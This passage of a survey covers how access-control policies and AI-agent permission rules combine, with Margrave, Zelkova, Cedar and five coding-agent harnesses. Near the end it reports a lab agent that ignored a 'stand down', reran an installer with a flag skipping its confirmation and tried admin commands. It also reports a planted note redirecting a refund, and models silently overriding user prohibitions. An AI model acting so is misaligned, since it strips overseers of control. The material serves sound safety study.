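| Delete F5 | None | |
| Delete F2 | Infected laptop, any port; audit team, any port except 443 and 445; other offices except contractors, any port except 443 | Permit to Deny |

An administrator might move F4 to the top so that the firewall handles web traffic after a single check. The move doesn't alter any rule's text, but it lets contractors reach the file server on port 443. Deleting F2 affects three groups of computers differently, because F3, F4 and F5 then decide packets that F2 used to decide.

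### Adding a permit to the merger files

Suppose someone adds a rule, R6, that permits contractors to read files in /projects/merger/public. R1 still permits account holders to read all project files, R2 denies contractors the merger folder, and R3 permits the audit team to read it. As before, contractors and the audit team are subgroups of account holders, and the default is to deny.

| Combining algorithm | Requests that change from Deny to Permit |
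|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | None |
| First-applicable: R1, R2, R3, with R6 anywhere | None |
| First-applicable: R2, R1, R3, R6 | None |
| First-applicable: R6, R2, R1, R3 | Any contractor reading a file in the public folder |
| First-applicable: R3, R6, R2, R1 | Any contractor not on the audit team reading a file in the public folder |
| Most-specific-takes-precedence, deny wins ties | Any contractor reading a file in the public folder |
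| Most-specific-takes-precedence, permit wins ties | Any contractor not on the audit team reading a file in the public folder |

No other request changes in any of these cases. Under deny-overrides, R6 has no effect because R2 denies every request that R6 permits. Under most-specific-takes-precedence with deny winning ties, the edit also permits the request from Dana, the contractor on the audit team. That request used to be denied because R2 and R3 tied. R6 is narrower than R2 and displaces it, so only the two permits, R3 and R6, remain.

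To let contractors into the public folder under deny-overrides, the legal department has to exclude it from R2. R1 then permits them to read it, so R6 is unnecessary. But R2 covers every action and R1 only reading, so if a contractor asks to delete a file in the folder, the result changes from Deny to Not Applicable. The closed default still refuses the request, but a later rule permitting all account holders to delete files would let contractors delete files there too. A tool that recorded only whether access succeeds would not show this change.

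### How Margrave compares two policies

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, presented Margrave, which finds such differences between XACML policies. They imagine a company that discovers sensitive information on a public web page. The administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else changed. Margrave would find out in these steps:

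1. Create a yes-or-no variable for each attribute value that the policy mentions, such as "role is student".
2. Turn each rule into a decision diagram, much like the firewall diagrams but with Not Applicable as a third possible ending. Every diagram tests the variables in the same order, and Margrave stores identical parts once and omits tests that make no difference.
3. Combine the rules' diagrams by following them from the top together. Where the paths end, apply the policy's combining algorithm to the results.
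4. Mark impossible requests as excluded, such as those from someone who is both a student and a professor, if the university doesn't allow that.
5. Follow the old and new policies' diagrams together in the same way, and label each path with its pair of results, such as "Deny to Permit". Each version has four possible endings, so there are 16 pairs.
6. Query the combined diagram, for example by listing the roles that appear in any change from Deny to Permit.

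Fisler and colleagues try this on a university's rules for grades. Professors assign internal and external grades, and students receive external ones. A careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight combinations of attributes for which the decision changes from Not Applicable to Permit, and four of them involve external grades. Teaching assistants should have nothing to do with external grades, so an attentive administrator would notice the mistake even without a written requirement. After the correction, the changes involve only teaching assistants and internal grades.

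Another edit lets professors' relatives take courses and receive grades. The list of changes includes people who are both professors and relatives of professors, such as a married couple who both teach. These people could assign external grades and also receive them. Fisler and colleagues found most of the errors in their example by reading such lists, though they had to read them closely.

The exclusions in step 4 need care. A XACML request can name several actions at once, so under the first version of the grading policy a student could ask to receive a grade and assign one in the same request. The policy allowed the whole request because it permitted the student to receive a grade. Fisler and colleagues removed the error by assuming that each request names one action and one resource, so the result is correct only if the software sends only such requests.

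### The conference manager

Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on Continue, a web application that several academic conferences had used to handle submitted papers and reviews. Its developers had adopted a formal access policy after testing revealed errors involving people with conflicting roles.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variables in the policy | 50 |
| Nodes in its diagram | 1,268, or 817 after excluding impossible requests |
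| Reading the policy and building the diagram | 2,050 milliseconds |
| Applying the exclusions | 20 milliseconds |
| Checking each of 12 requirements | Too fast for a millisecond clock |
| Comparing two versions | 2 milliseconds |

Building the diagram took almost all the time. Some of the errors that the checks reported came from how the researchers had modelled the policy, and others appeared to be real bugs. When Fisler and colleagues tried Alloy, a general-purpose modelling tool, in its most natural style, it ran out of memory on less than a third of the same policy.

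As with FIREMAN's diagrams, the diagrams can grow exponentially in the worst case, so results for small policies prove little about large ones. A security specialist at a big American financial institution told Fisler and colleagues that its policies typically had 5 to 20 attribute values and at most about 100. However, a European bank's policy, described in a published study, seemed to need at least 432. Fisler and colleagues were optimistic because engineers regularly use such diagrams to check hardware and other systems with hundreds of variables. A thesis on a later version, *Margrave*, extends the queries to sets of interacting policies, such as those in network routers.

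### Zelkova and the solver-based method

Margrave treats each attribute value as a separate variable, which suits short lists of roles and actions. AWS policies also contain text patterns and ranges of network addresses, and one pattern may match everything another does. Amazon's analysis tool, Zelkova, therefore translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. SMT solvers can handle text, numbers and addresses.

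As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain, the formula for a policy is true when some allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does. In the merger example, let A₁, A₃ and A₆ mean that R1, R3 and R6 apply, and let B mean that R2 applies:

- Old policy: (A₁ ∨ A₃) ∧ ¬B
- New policy: (A₁ ∨ A₃ ∨ A₆) ∧ ¬B

A newly allowed request must make the second formula true and the first false, which simplifies to A₆ ∧ ¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₃ ∧ ¬B. But whenever R6 applies, the person is a contractor and the file is in the merger folder, so R2 applies too. A₆ and ¬B therefore can't both be true, so the solver proves that the edit grants no new access.

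Zelkova checks whether each of two policies allows everything the other does. It reports whether the first is more permissive than the second, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable (each allows something the other doesn't). In an example from Backes and colleagues, one policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Another lets everyone read everything in the course folder but denies students the answers. The second allows everything the first does, but it also lets anyone in the world read the rest of the folder, including the class roster. Someone could miss this difference when replacing the first policy with the second to simplify it.

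Wildcards in the patterns make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, or returns "unknown" if they run out of time. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Backes and colleagues reported that it was used up to tens of millions of times a day, and Torlak now gives a figure of a billion.

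### Checks for new access

In November 2023 Amazon began letting customers run such comparisons on their own policies through IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), a company can build the checks into its release process, so that an edited policy goes into use only if it passes. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how someone editing a policy can also run the check manually, comparing the edited version with the existing one to see which statement grants new access. AWS charges for each check.

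The check only detects newly granted access. Adding a deny never grants access, so the check passes even a deny that locks out all of a company's administrators.

Checking one policy can also give the wrong answer when several policies determine the decision. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in account 111 requests to read a storage bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 without mentioning Ace, and Ace's own policy allows reading the bucket. AWS grants the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace. But an analysis of the bucket's policy alone finds no permission for Ace, so a check that requires both policies to allow Ace would wrongly predict a refusal.

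Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models this passing on of permissions and uses Zelkova for the individual policies. Its results matched the real authorization engine's in all of the roughly 1,500 test cases, which covered the ways different types of policy can combine. The tests also uncovered two cases that AWS's documentation had not fully described, and AWS then revised the documentation.

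One team at Amazon uses the tool before changing its service control policies, the organisation-wide limits on what accounts may do. The tool checks that the change allows nothing forbidden and that applications keep the permissions they need. The check for new access that Amazon offers customers doesn't cover the second point. The median response time is 182 milliseconds. In 2025 the tool was available only inside Amazon, though Barnett and colleagues were working on versions for customers.

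### Comparing Cedar policies

Cedar has open-source tools of the same kind. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application. Its original policy lets people view and comment on their own photos and other people's non-private image files. For readability, a developer splits the policy into three rules that permit owners, permit access to image files, and forbid access to anything private. Comparing the two versions shows that the new one is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the second permit rule makes the versions equivalent.

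The developer in this example gets only the verdict "less permissive" and has to work out why. The underlying method can give more detail, and Torlak's proved version of it returns a specific request on which a property fails. Torlak also proves that, if the solver is correct, the analysis neither misses a difference nor reports a false one for requests and data that match the schema. Zelkova has only the guarantee against missed differences. In tests on eight sample applications, a demonstration tool built on Torlak's work took less than 60 milliseconds for a typical query and found redundant or shadowed rules in three of the applications. Version 4.11 of Cedar's command-line program includes a command for this kind of analysis.

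### Searching a single version for faults

Comparing versions can't reveal a fault that both share. Ramli (2015), in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*, searches a single XACML 3.0 policy for three kinds of problem. In answer set programming, the programmer states conditions and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. To look for a gap or a conflict, the solver picks one value for each attribute from a list, and the program accepts only combinations that produce the problem. Each solution is a request that exposes the problem.

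| Problem | Definition | Example in the merger policy with R6, under deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The whole policy returns Not Applicable for some request | An employee asks to delete a project file |
| Conflict | One rule permits a request and another denies it | A contractor asks to read a merger file (R1 and R2) |
| Unreachable rule | The rule never applies, or other rules always override it | R6, which R2 always overrides |

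Whether a rule is unreachable depends on the combining algorithm. Under first-applicable, a rule is unreachable if an earlier rule applies whenever it does, much like a shadowed rule in a firewall. Under deny-overrides, R3 is reachable because its effect can match the final decision when an employee on the audit team reads a merger file. The company could still delete R3 without changing any decision, since R1 permits the same request. Ramli leaves this kind of redundancy for future work.

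Ramli's program for finding unreachable rules contains a mistake. The definition requires checking every request, but the program builds a single request containing all the listed values and marks a rule as removable if other rules override it there. In the merger policy, that request comes from someone who is a contractor, an employee and an auditor at once. R2 denies it, so the program would mark R1 as removable, and deleting R1 would lock ordinary employees out of the project files. Comparing the policy with and without R1 would reveal the problem before anyone deleted the rule.

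Ramli also leaves out Indeterminate, reasoning that errors arise only when a system is running. The search therefore can't find requests that succeed because a deny rule produced an error. It covers only the attribute values on the list, and Ramli gives no running times.

### Deciding which changes were intended

A comparison shows that contractors will gain access to the public folder, but not whether the company wanted that. An empty result is reassuring after someone tidies up a policy, but under deny-overrides it means that R6 has not had its intended effect.

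Checking a policy against formal requirements would separate good changes from bad ones, but few organisations have written such requirements. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how Access Analyzer instead finds out who has access and asks the customer which findings are intended. Access Analyzer uses a method from *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that condenses a policy into a short set of statements about who can reach a resource. People have to read the results, so presentation matters. Margrave's original output was rows of ones and zeros, which Fisler and colleagues admitted was not yet suitable for ordinary users.

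A comparison of policies also misses changes in the facts they rely on. Adding Dana to the audit team changes which rules apply to Dana without changing the policy, so the comparison finds no difference.

Finally, all these tools need conditions that software can translate exactly. Fisler and colleagues left complex conditions out of Margrave, and Zelkova returns "unknown" for anything it can't handle. If R6 permitted contractors to read "whatever they need for the audit", no tool could list the requests whose outcomes would change until somebody defined which files the audit requires.

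## How the permission rules of AI agents are combined

Developers who use AI coding agents now write permission rules too, often a few lines in a settings file. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness. The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, and the harness checks the rules before carrying it out. In XACML's terms, the harness is both the decision point and the enforcement point.

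These rules apply no matter what the model tries to do. Anthropic explains that written instructions to its coding agent, Claude Code, affect which actions the model attempts but not which ones the program allows. How a model handles conflicting written instructions is a separate question.

### The procedures of five products

Rules in each of these products have one of three effects: allow, deny or ask. An ask rule pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses the action.

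- Claude Code looks through the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no preference.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finds every rule that matches and applies the strictest, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow.
- Gemini CLI gives each rule a number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins, as Google's *Policy engine* explains.
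- OpenCode, an open-source agent, reads its rules in order, and the last match wins. OpenCode's *Permissions* adds that if an action involves several resources, such as an edit to three files, OpenCode decides each one separately and applies the strictest result.
- Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents, looks through the deny rules, then the allow rules, then the ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*.

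These procedures can change within months. The descriptions of Claude Code, OpenCode and Docker Agent date from November 2026, and that of Codex from May, when OpenAI still called its rules experimental. Between July and November, OpenCode began splitting compound shell commands into parts before checking them, and stopped asking by default before the agent accessed files outside the project. Google has moved individual users to Antigravity CLI and since June 2026 has refused personal accounts on Gemini CLI, according to Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*. In October, Gemini CLI still worked with an API key.

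### Two rule sets in five products

Git is a program that manages versions of files. The command `git commit` records changes on the developer's own computer, and `git push` uploads them to a shared server. Suppose a developer writes two alternative sets of rules, in which each rule covers every command that begins with the words it specifies.

Set A:

1. Allow `git`.
2. Deny `git push`.
3. Allow `git push origin docs`, which uploads only the documentation branch.

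Set B:

1. Allow `git`.
2. Ask before `git push`.

| Product | `git commit`, either set | Set A: push to the main branch | Set A: push to the docs branch | Set B: any push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allow | Deny | Deny | Ask |
| Codex | Allow | Deny | Deny | Ask |
| Gemini CLI, numbers rising down the list | Allow | Deny | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI, numbers falling down the list | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
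| OpenCode, rules in the order above | Allow | Deny | Allow | Ask |
| OpenCode, rules in reverse order | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Docker Agent | Allow | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Claude Code and Codex reach the same decision because checking the effects from strictest to loosest gives the same answer as taking the strictest match. Both extend deny-overrides to three effects, so rule order doesn't matter. But the third rule in Set A never changes the decision, much like R3 for Dana, the contractor on the audit team.

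Gemini CLI and OpenCode allow the docs push because the third rule outranks the second. The developer probably wanted this result, but it depends on the rules' priority numbers in Gemini CLI and on their order in OpenCode. If the broad allow for `git` has the highest number in Gemini CLI, or comes last in OpenCode, it overrides the deny and the agent can push to the main branch. OpenCode works like a last-match firewall, and Gemini CLI like a first-match firewall that sorts its rules by priority number.

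Docker Agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so on Set B the permit for `git` allows every push without prompting the developer, whatever the order of the rules. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule if an action needs confirmation.

"Allow" also means different things in different agents. In Codex, an allowed command runs outside the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. In Claude Code, an allow rule removes the permission prompt, and the sandbox is a separate setting. Anthropic and Docker both recommend a sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

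To get the intended result from Set A in Claude Code, the developer can remove the deny and the broad allow, and allow the wanted commands one by one, including the docs push. A push to the main branch then matches no rule, so Claude Code asks about it in Manual mode. For files, Claude Code also lets authors put an exception inside a deny, such as blocking every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception affects only rules from the same source, so a project can't use one to cancel its organisation's deny.

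OpenCode combines rules at two levels, first within each part of a command and then across the parts. If the agent asks to commit and then push to the main branch in a single command, last-match allows the commit and denies the push, so OpenCode refuses the whole command. Similarly, Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies to run without one.

### What "ask" adds

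An allow or deny rule fixes the decision in advance, whereas an ask rule leaves it to a person who can see the actual command. Ask rules are useful when whoever writes the rule can't describe the acceptable cases precisely, such as which files contractors need for an audit, but they require someone to keep answering the prompts.

Products differ on whether ask or allow takes precedence when both apply. Claude Code and Codex treat ask as stricter, so an ask rule can make an exception to a broad allow. In Docker Agent and Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, allow takes precedence. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that this lets a user who has already checked a tool add an allow for the current conversation and skip further approvals. In Claude Code, an ask rule still applies after the user adds an allow.

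Docker's choice means that ask rules in an agent's file have little effect. When no deny or allow rule matches, Docker Agent falls back on a "safety mode" that the user can choose. Strict mode asks about everything anyway, and the other three modes override these ask rules. The rules therefore matter mostly in sessions with no chosen mode, where they make the agent ask before using a read-only tool that would otherwise run.

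When a user answers a permission prompt by choosing not to be asked again, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can all save a new allow rule, which may cover more than the command in the prompt. In OpenCode, always allowing `git status --short` may save a rule that allows every `git status` command. Saved approvals in OpenCode never override a deny in the settings.

### When nobody is there to answer

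Agents also run overnight or as part of automatic builds, when no one can answer a prompt. The outcome then depends on the product and its mode:

| Product | What happens to an action that needs approval |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The program refuses it whenever it runs non-interactively. |
| Claude Code | The `dontAsk` mode refuses it. |
| Docker Agent | The `restricted` mode runs calls it classes as safe and refuses the rest, unless an allow rule covers them. |
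| OpenCode | In July, the program refused it unless the user had started the run with an option that approved each request once. The November documentation leaves the choice to the software that starts the agent. |
| Azure SRE Agent | The Autonomous mode approves it. |

An ask rule can therefore act as a deny in one product and an allow in another. Products that deny the action risk the problem of Sloman's archiver, whose backups fail because nobody wrote the permit it needs. In Azure SRE Agent, an ask rule has no effect in runs that nobody supervises.

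### Rules from users, projects and organisations

A developer's own settings are one source of rules. The company may impose others, and a project may include some written by whoever set it up.

| Product | When sources disagree | Rules that come with a project or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A deny from any source wins, then an ask | Allow rules apply only after the user has said that they trust the folder; deny and ask rules apply at once |
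| Codex | The strictest rule from any source wins | No project rules apply until the user trusts the project |
| Gemini CLI | The administrator's rules beat the user's, which beat the project's | Project rules had no effect as of August 2026 |
| OpenCode | The later rule wins, and rules for a particular agent come last | An allow for one agent can override a deny for all agents |
| Docker Agent | A deny from the user or the agent's author wins, then an allow from either | The author's allow rules apply unless a deny matches |

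In Gemini CLI, ranking rules by source also lets an allow override a deny. The program ranks each rule by dividing its number, from 0 to 999, by 1,000 and adding 4 for a user's rule or 5 for an administrator's. A user's deny can reach at most 4.999, while an administrator's allow starts at 5, so users can't forbid their agent anything the administrator has allowed, whereas in Claude Code they can. Google's examples in May still used an older numbering, which gave a project rule 2.010 where the current formula gives 3.010. By August, a newer version of Google's *Policy engine* carried a warning that project rules did not work at all, so any prohibitions a team had put there gave it no protection.

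Under OpenCode's ordering, nobody has a veto, so OpenCode has a separate list of policies that can only deny. It applies these policies after all other rules, and an organisation's policies override a project's. Claude Code doesn't need such a list for its settings files, because a deny in any of them holds. However, users can install add-ons called mods, and on a personal machine a mod's approval can override a deny rule. Where a company manages the settings, the deny rule holds by default.

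### Proposed invariants for precedence

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tries to state what every harness should guarantee, whichever procedure it uses. Three of the proposed invariants concern precedence:

- The harness decides refusals before it considers the current mode, any automatic check or a person's approval.
- Nothing that comes later can turn a deny or an ask into an allow.
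- An allow rule in a project's files has no effect until the user trusts the folder.

Claude Code's settings follow the third. Docker Agent deliberately departs from the second by letting its autonomous mode run actions that an agent's ask rules cover. Joshi also proposes that the harness determine for each task whether someone is watching and, if no one is, immediately refuse anything that needs approval.

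The evidence comes mainly from one system, Crewroom, which Joshi built. Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand, without recording versions or dates, and adopted some of their patterns. "Tested" in the paper means that a test passed in Crewroom, yet the first invariant fails there. Crewroom meets 11 of the 30 items on the paper's checklist and fails 14, and Joshi did not test the other five. The invariants are better read as things to check than as findings about how agents behave.

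### Naming which rule wins

The five products apply one procedure to every conflict. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a system that lets policy authors settle conflicts one at a time. (This Joshi is not the author of Crewroom.) AgenticRei uses an older policy language, Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (releases from an obligation).

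In one of their examples, an organisation prohibits agents from exporting regulated data, and a second rule permits the export if the agent has a credential from a named compliance office. A meta-policy gives the permission priority over the prohibition. This priority covers only that pair of rules, so other prohibitions still apply. For the merger files, the company could give R3 priority over R2 and R2 priority over R1, which would admit auditors and keep out other contractors.

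A Cedar author can get the export policy's decisions by writing the exception into the prohibition with an "unless" clause, so Joshi and colleagues' argument that engines such as Cedar can't express the policy is too strong as a claim about decisions. Rei, however, keeps the two rules separate and lets a higher authority control the statement that ranks them, and so decide which one prevails.

AgenticRei also attaches duties to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei can't make the agent send the notice, but it records the duty and its deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

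AgenticRei denies the action if its engine fails or times out, whereas Cedar ignores a rule that fails. In a prototype on one machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds. The prototype simulated the credential checks and does not yet connect to widely used agent software. Rei lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance, so a policy author has to notice each conflict before ranking the two rules.

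### Permissions that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that an agent can use only a limited number of times. Their language, Agenra, searches the permissions in order and charges each action to the first one that covers it and has uses left. Suppose a task requires the agent to delete files A and B once each:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
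|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Both succeed | The second fails |
| A or B once; A once | Deleting B fails | Both succeed |

The second list differs from the first only in that its first permission is wider. Deleting A now uses up that permission, leaving none for B. Widening a permit never takes access away in an ordinary policy that contains only permits, but when permissions can be used up, widening one can break a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one.

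A better rule for choosing which permission to use up doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete A or B, another lets it delete A or C, and each can be used once. If the agent deletes A first, the system has to use up one of the permissions without knowing what the agent will try to delete next. If it uses up the first, the agent can't delete B later, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't delete C.

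Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each change to the permissions. Software proposes how to match the old usage counts to the new ones. Lean, the proof-checking language that Cedar's developers used, then checks that the new list can cover every action that the old list could. In a test on 51 changes that the team wrote, the method approved all 21 that kept every task working and none of the 30 that broke one. A rejection doesn't prove that a change is harmful, and the guarantee assumes that the agent makes one call at a time.

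An approved change to an agent's permission rules can still be unsafe. For example, if an agent is allowed to send a report only once and someone raises the limit to two, every old task still works, but the agent can now send the report twice.

### Rules over a model's judgements

The rules in all these systems need conditions that software can evaluate. *MetaPermit* gets some of those conditions from a language model. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five questions about each tool call:

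- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a preliminary step, in a supporting role, or not at all?
- Does the user's request justify the details of the call?

The answers can combine in only 96 ways. The first matching rule in a fixed list decides each combination, and a final rule denies anything left over, so an administrator can check the whole policy. In one example, Alice asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note among her transactions contains an instruction to pay Eve instead. The model classifies the payment to Eve as not justified by Alice's request, and a rule denies it. The agent receives the reason and pays Bob.

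Ma and colleagues tested this on 7,545 cases in which text was planted to misdirect an agent. With the model Qwen3-235B, the attacks succeeded in 26% of cases without protection and in none with MetaPermit. MetaPermit also lowered the share of tasks completed from 62% to 50%, compared with 42% under each of two rival defences. Most of the loss was in open-ended tasks. Completion of shopping tasks fell from 45% to 9%, probably in part because a shopping agent sometimes has to act on information that the user did not supply.

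The fixed rules make decisions only somewhat more consistent. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 tool calls through a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, 20 times. The model's five answers were the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the calls. The final decision was always the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the model made the decision itself. With the rules, the other 58% were allowed on some runs and denied on others, even though the inputs were identical. First-match always gives the same result for the same five answers, but it can't correct a wrong answer from the model.

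## Whether a combining rule can govern written instructions to an AI

Many people who use AI agents never write a permission rule. They type standing instructions in a chat message or a settings file, or let the agent save them as notes. A combining algorithm can't directly settle a conflict between two such instructions, because its inputs are results such as permit or deny, not sentences. Using one requires first working out whether each instruction applies to the proposed action, what effect it has and, if the scheme ranks rules, how it ranks.

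Suppose a company's AI agent answers its customers. An account manager has told the agent, "Never email clients after 5 pm." The support department's procedure includes "Answer urgent tickets at once." At 6 pm a client reports that its server is down and marks the ticket urgent. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, uses a similar pair of instructions to illustrate conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a company's procedures.

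### What the wording leaves open

The words alone don't settle whether the manager's instruction applies. If the manager is in London and the client in Los Angeles, 6 pm for the manager is 10 am for the client. A reply typed into the ticket system may reach the client as an email. "After 5 pm" presumably ends the next morning, but the manager didn't give an hour. Whether the department's instruction applies depends on who decides that a ticket is urgent. If the client's tick is enough, any client can trigger that instruction.

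The effect of each instruction is unclear too. "Never" suggests a prohibition, though the manager may have meant a preference. "Answer at once" is a duty, so the conflict is between a duty and a prohibition, like the one that stopped Sloman's archiver from making backups, rather than between a permit and a deny. A phone call would satisfy both instructions if it counts as an answer. If it doesn't, the agent has to know whether a duty to answer includes permission to send email.

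Neither instruction ranks higher by being more specific. One covers every evening email to a client and the other covers urgent tickets at any hour, so the 6 pm ticket falls in the overlap, as Dana's request did. The manager may or may not outrank the support department. Both instructions use absolute language, so emphasis doesn't rank them either.

People also leave out exceptions that they expect a sensible reader to supply. Which exceptions those are depends on why they gave the instruction:

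| Why the manager gave the instruction | Should the agent email the client at 6 pm? |
|---|---|
| Clients complained about newsletters in the evening | Yes, since this client asked for help |
| An agent once promised a refund overnight, and nobody was there to catch it | Only if a person checks the message first |
| The client's contract bars contact outside office hours | No, unless the contract exempts emergencies |
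| Staff felt obliged to deal with clients' replies in the evening | Probably, if somebody is already on call |

In an access-control policy, an exception exists only if someone writes it. The same written instruction to an AI agent can have different exceptions depending on the reason behind it, which the agent may not know.

A later message can change an instruction without mentioning it. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the morning's emails without senders' names, for privacy, and then asks who sent one of them. Under deny-overrides the AI would refuse, and under last-match it would answer. A human assistant would probably answer, because the user made the rule and can lift it. If the company had made the rule to protect the senders, the user's question wouldn't lift it.

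### What models do with conflicting text

Without a stated order of precedence, the position of the text strongly affects which instruction a model follows. The most detailed measurements are in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026). The researchers kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how the instructions reached the model. The instructions came from the operator (whoever runs the agent), a configuration file, the user, a tool's output or a saved note. In one of the 1,080 scenarios, the five sources ask for five different ways of writing field names, and a reply can follow only one. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies.

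The table shows how often models followed a given instruction over a competing one, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions. The ranges cover models of different sizes, with and without a reasoning step before the reply.

| Instruction | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
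| Operator's, sent first, against a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Within one message, all the models lean towards first-applicable. Across separate messages, Qwen 3 leans towards last-match. The agent would probably follow the first of the manager's two instructions if they came in one message, but might well follow the second if they came in separate messages, a difference few people would expect.

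Developers usually put their policies in the system message, which the operator writes and which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same words opened a user message, with a label naming the operator. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, which may have affected the result.

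How a model resolves conflicts between two instructions also doesn't fully predict how it resolves conflicts among more. Under deny-overrides, knowing how each pair of results combines is enough to work out the result for any number of rules. Laddha and colleagues show that two models can agree on every pair of instructions and still choose differently among three. For conflicts among three or five instructions, even predictions based on each model's own pairwise results for the same sources in the same order were correct for only 44–70% of replies.

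The models in this study were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most instructions were single lines written by an AI. Pandey's July 2026 paper uses more realistic material. In each of its 52 scenarios, a note from the user's saved memory conflicts with a "skill", a file of procedures that a developer supplies to the agent. The conflicts concern facts, output format, procedure or permission. In the permission scenarios, the user's note forbids an action that the skill requires, such as migrating a database.

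Pandey tested three open-weight models in 1,383 runs. When the skill came before the note and neither was given precedence, Llama-3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97% of the permission runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. So a user who writes such a prohibition can't tell whether a model will follow it without testing that model.

In 89% of all runs, the user learned nothing about the conflict. The model named the conflict in 5% and stopped to ask in 6%. When a model acted by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. Laddha and colleagues likewise found that at most 3% of replies flagged a conflict or hedged. Both studies detected disclosures by searching for particular words or phrases, so they may have missed some. A working agent also usually reports to the user after its tool calls, so it may disclose more than Pandey's runs suggest. Still, a user whose instruction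 was overridden would often not find out, like the patients Muslim and Grégoire describe, who don't learn that a permit they stored has no effect.

### A general encouragement and a specific prohibition

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe a conflict in the written guidelines of a university laboratory's main AI agent. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any command on its computer. Its guidelines included "Be resourceful before asking" but also an instruction to ask first about anything uncertain.

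The agent recommended installing a new software tool. A second agent, which reviewed its work, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent sent the message "Stand down", and the main agent acknowledged it. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The events that followed took about twelve minutes:

1. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem in the laboratory's system.
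2. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would proceed "with your approval" and began installing at once.
3. The installer stopped to ask for confirmation. The agent ran it again with an option that skips the question, which installed 107 components and overwrote the list of existing ones.
4. The agent installed another package for the whole computer, tried and failed to set up a login, and then attempted a command that needed administrator rights. The operating system refused.
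5. The head noticed and told the agent to stop.

Deny-overrides and most-specific-takes-precedence would both have blocked the installation, since "stand down" was both a prohibition and the narrower instruction. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the forwarded thread made the general encouragement more prominent, but acknowledge that a single case can't show this. The agent had already favoured the tool, its guidelines conflicted, and nothing enforced the prohibition. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the incident, although the account relies mainly on logs.

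### Stating the precedence in the prompt

A developer can try to prevent such failures by writing the order of precedence into the prompt. This takes one sentence and works for instructions that no software could evaluate. Pandey tested a sentence telling the model that the skill must take "absolute and total precedence" over the user's memory in any contradiction. The table shows how often the skill won, before and after adding it:

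| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

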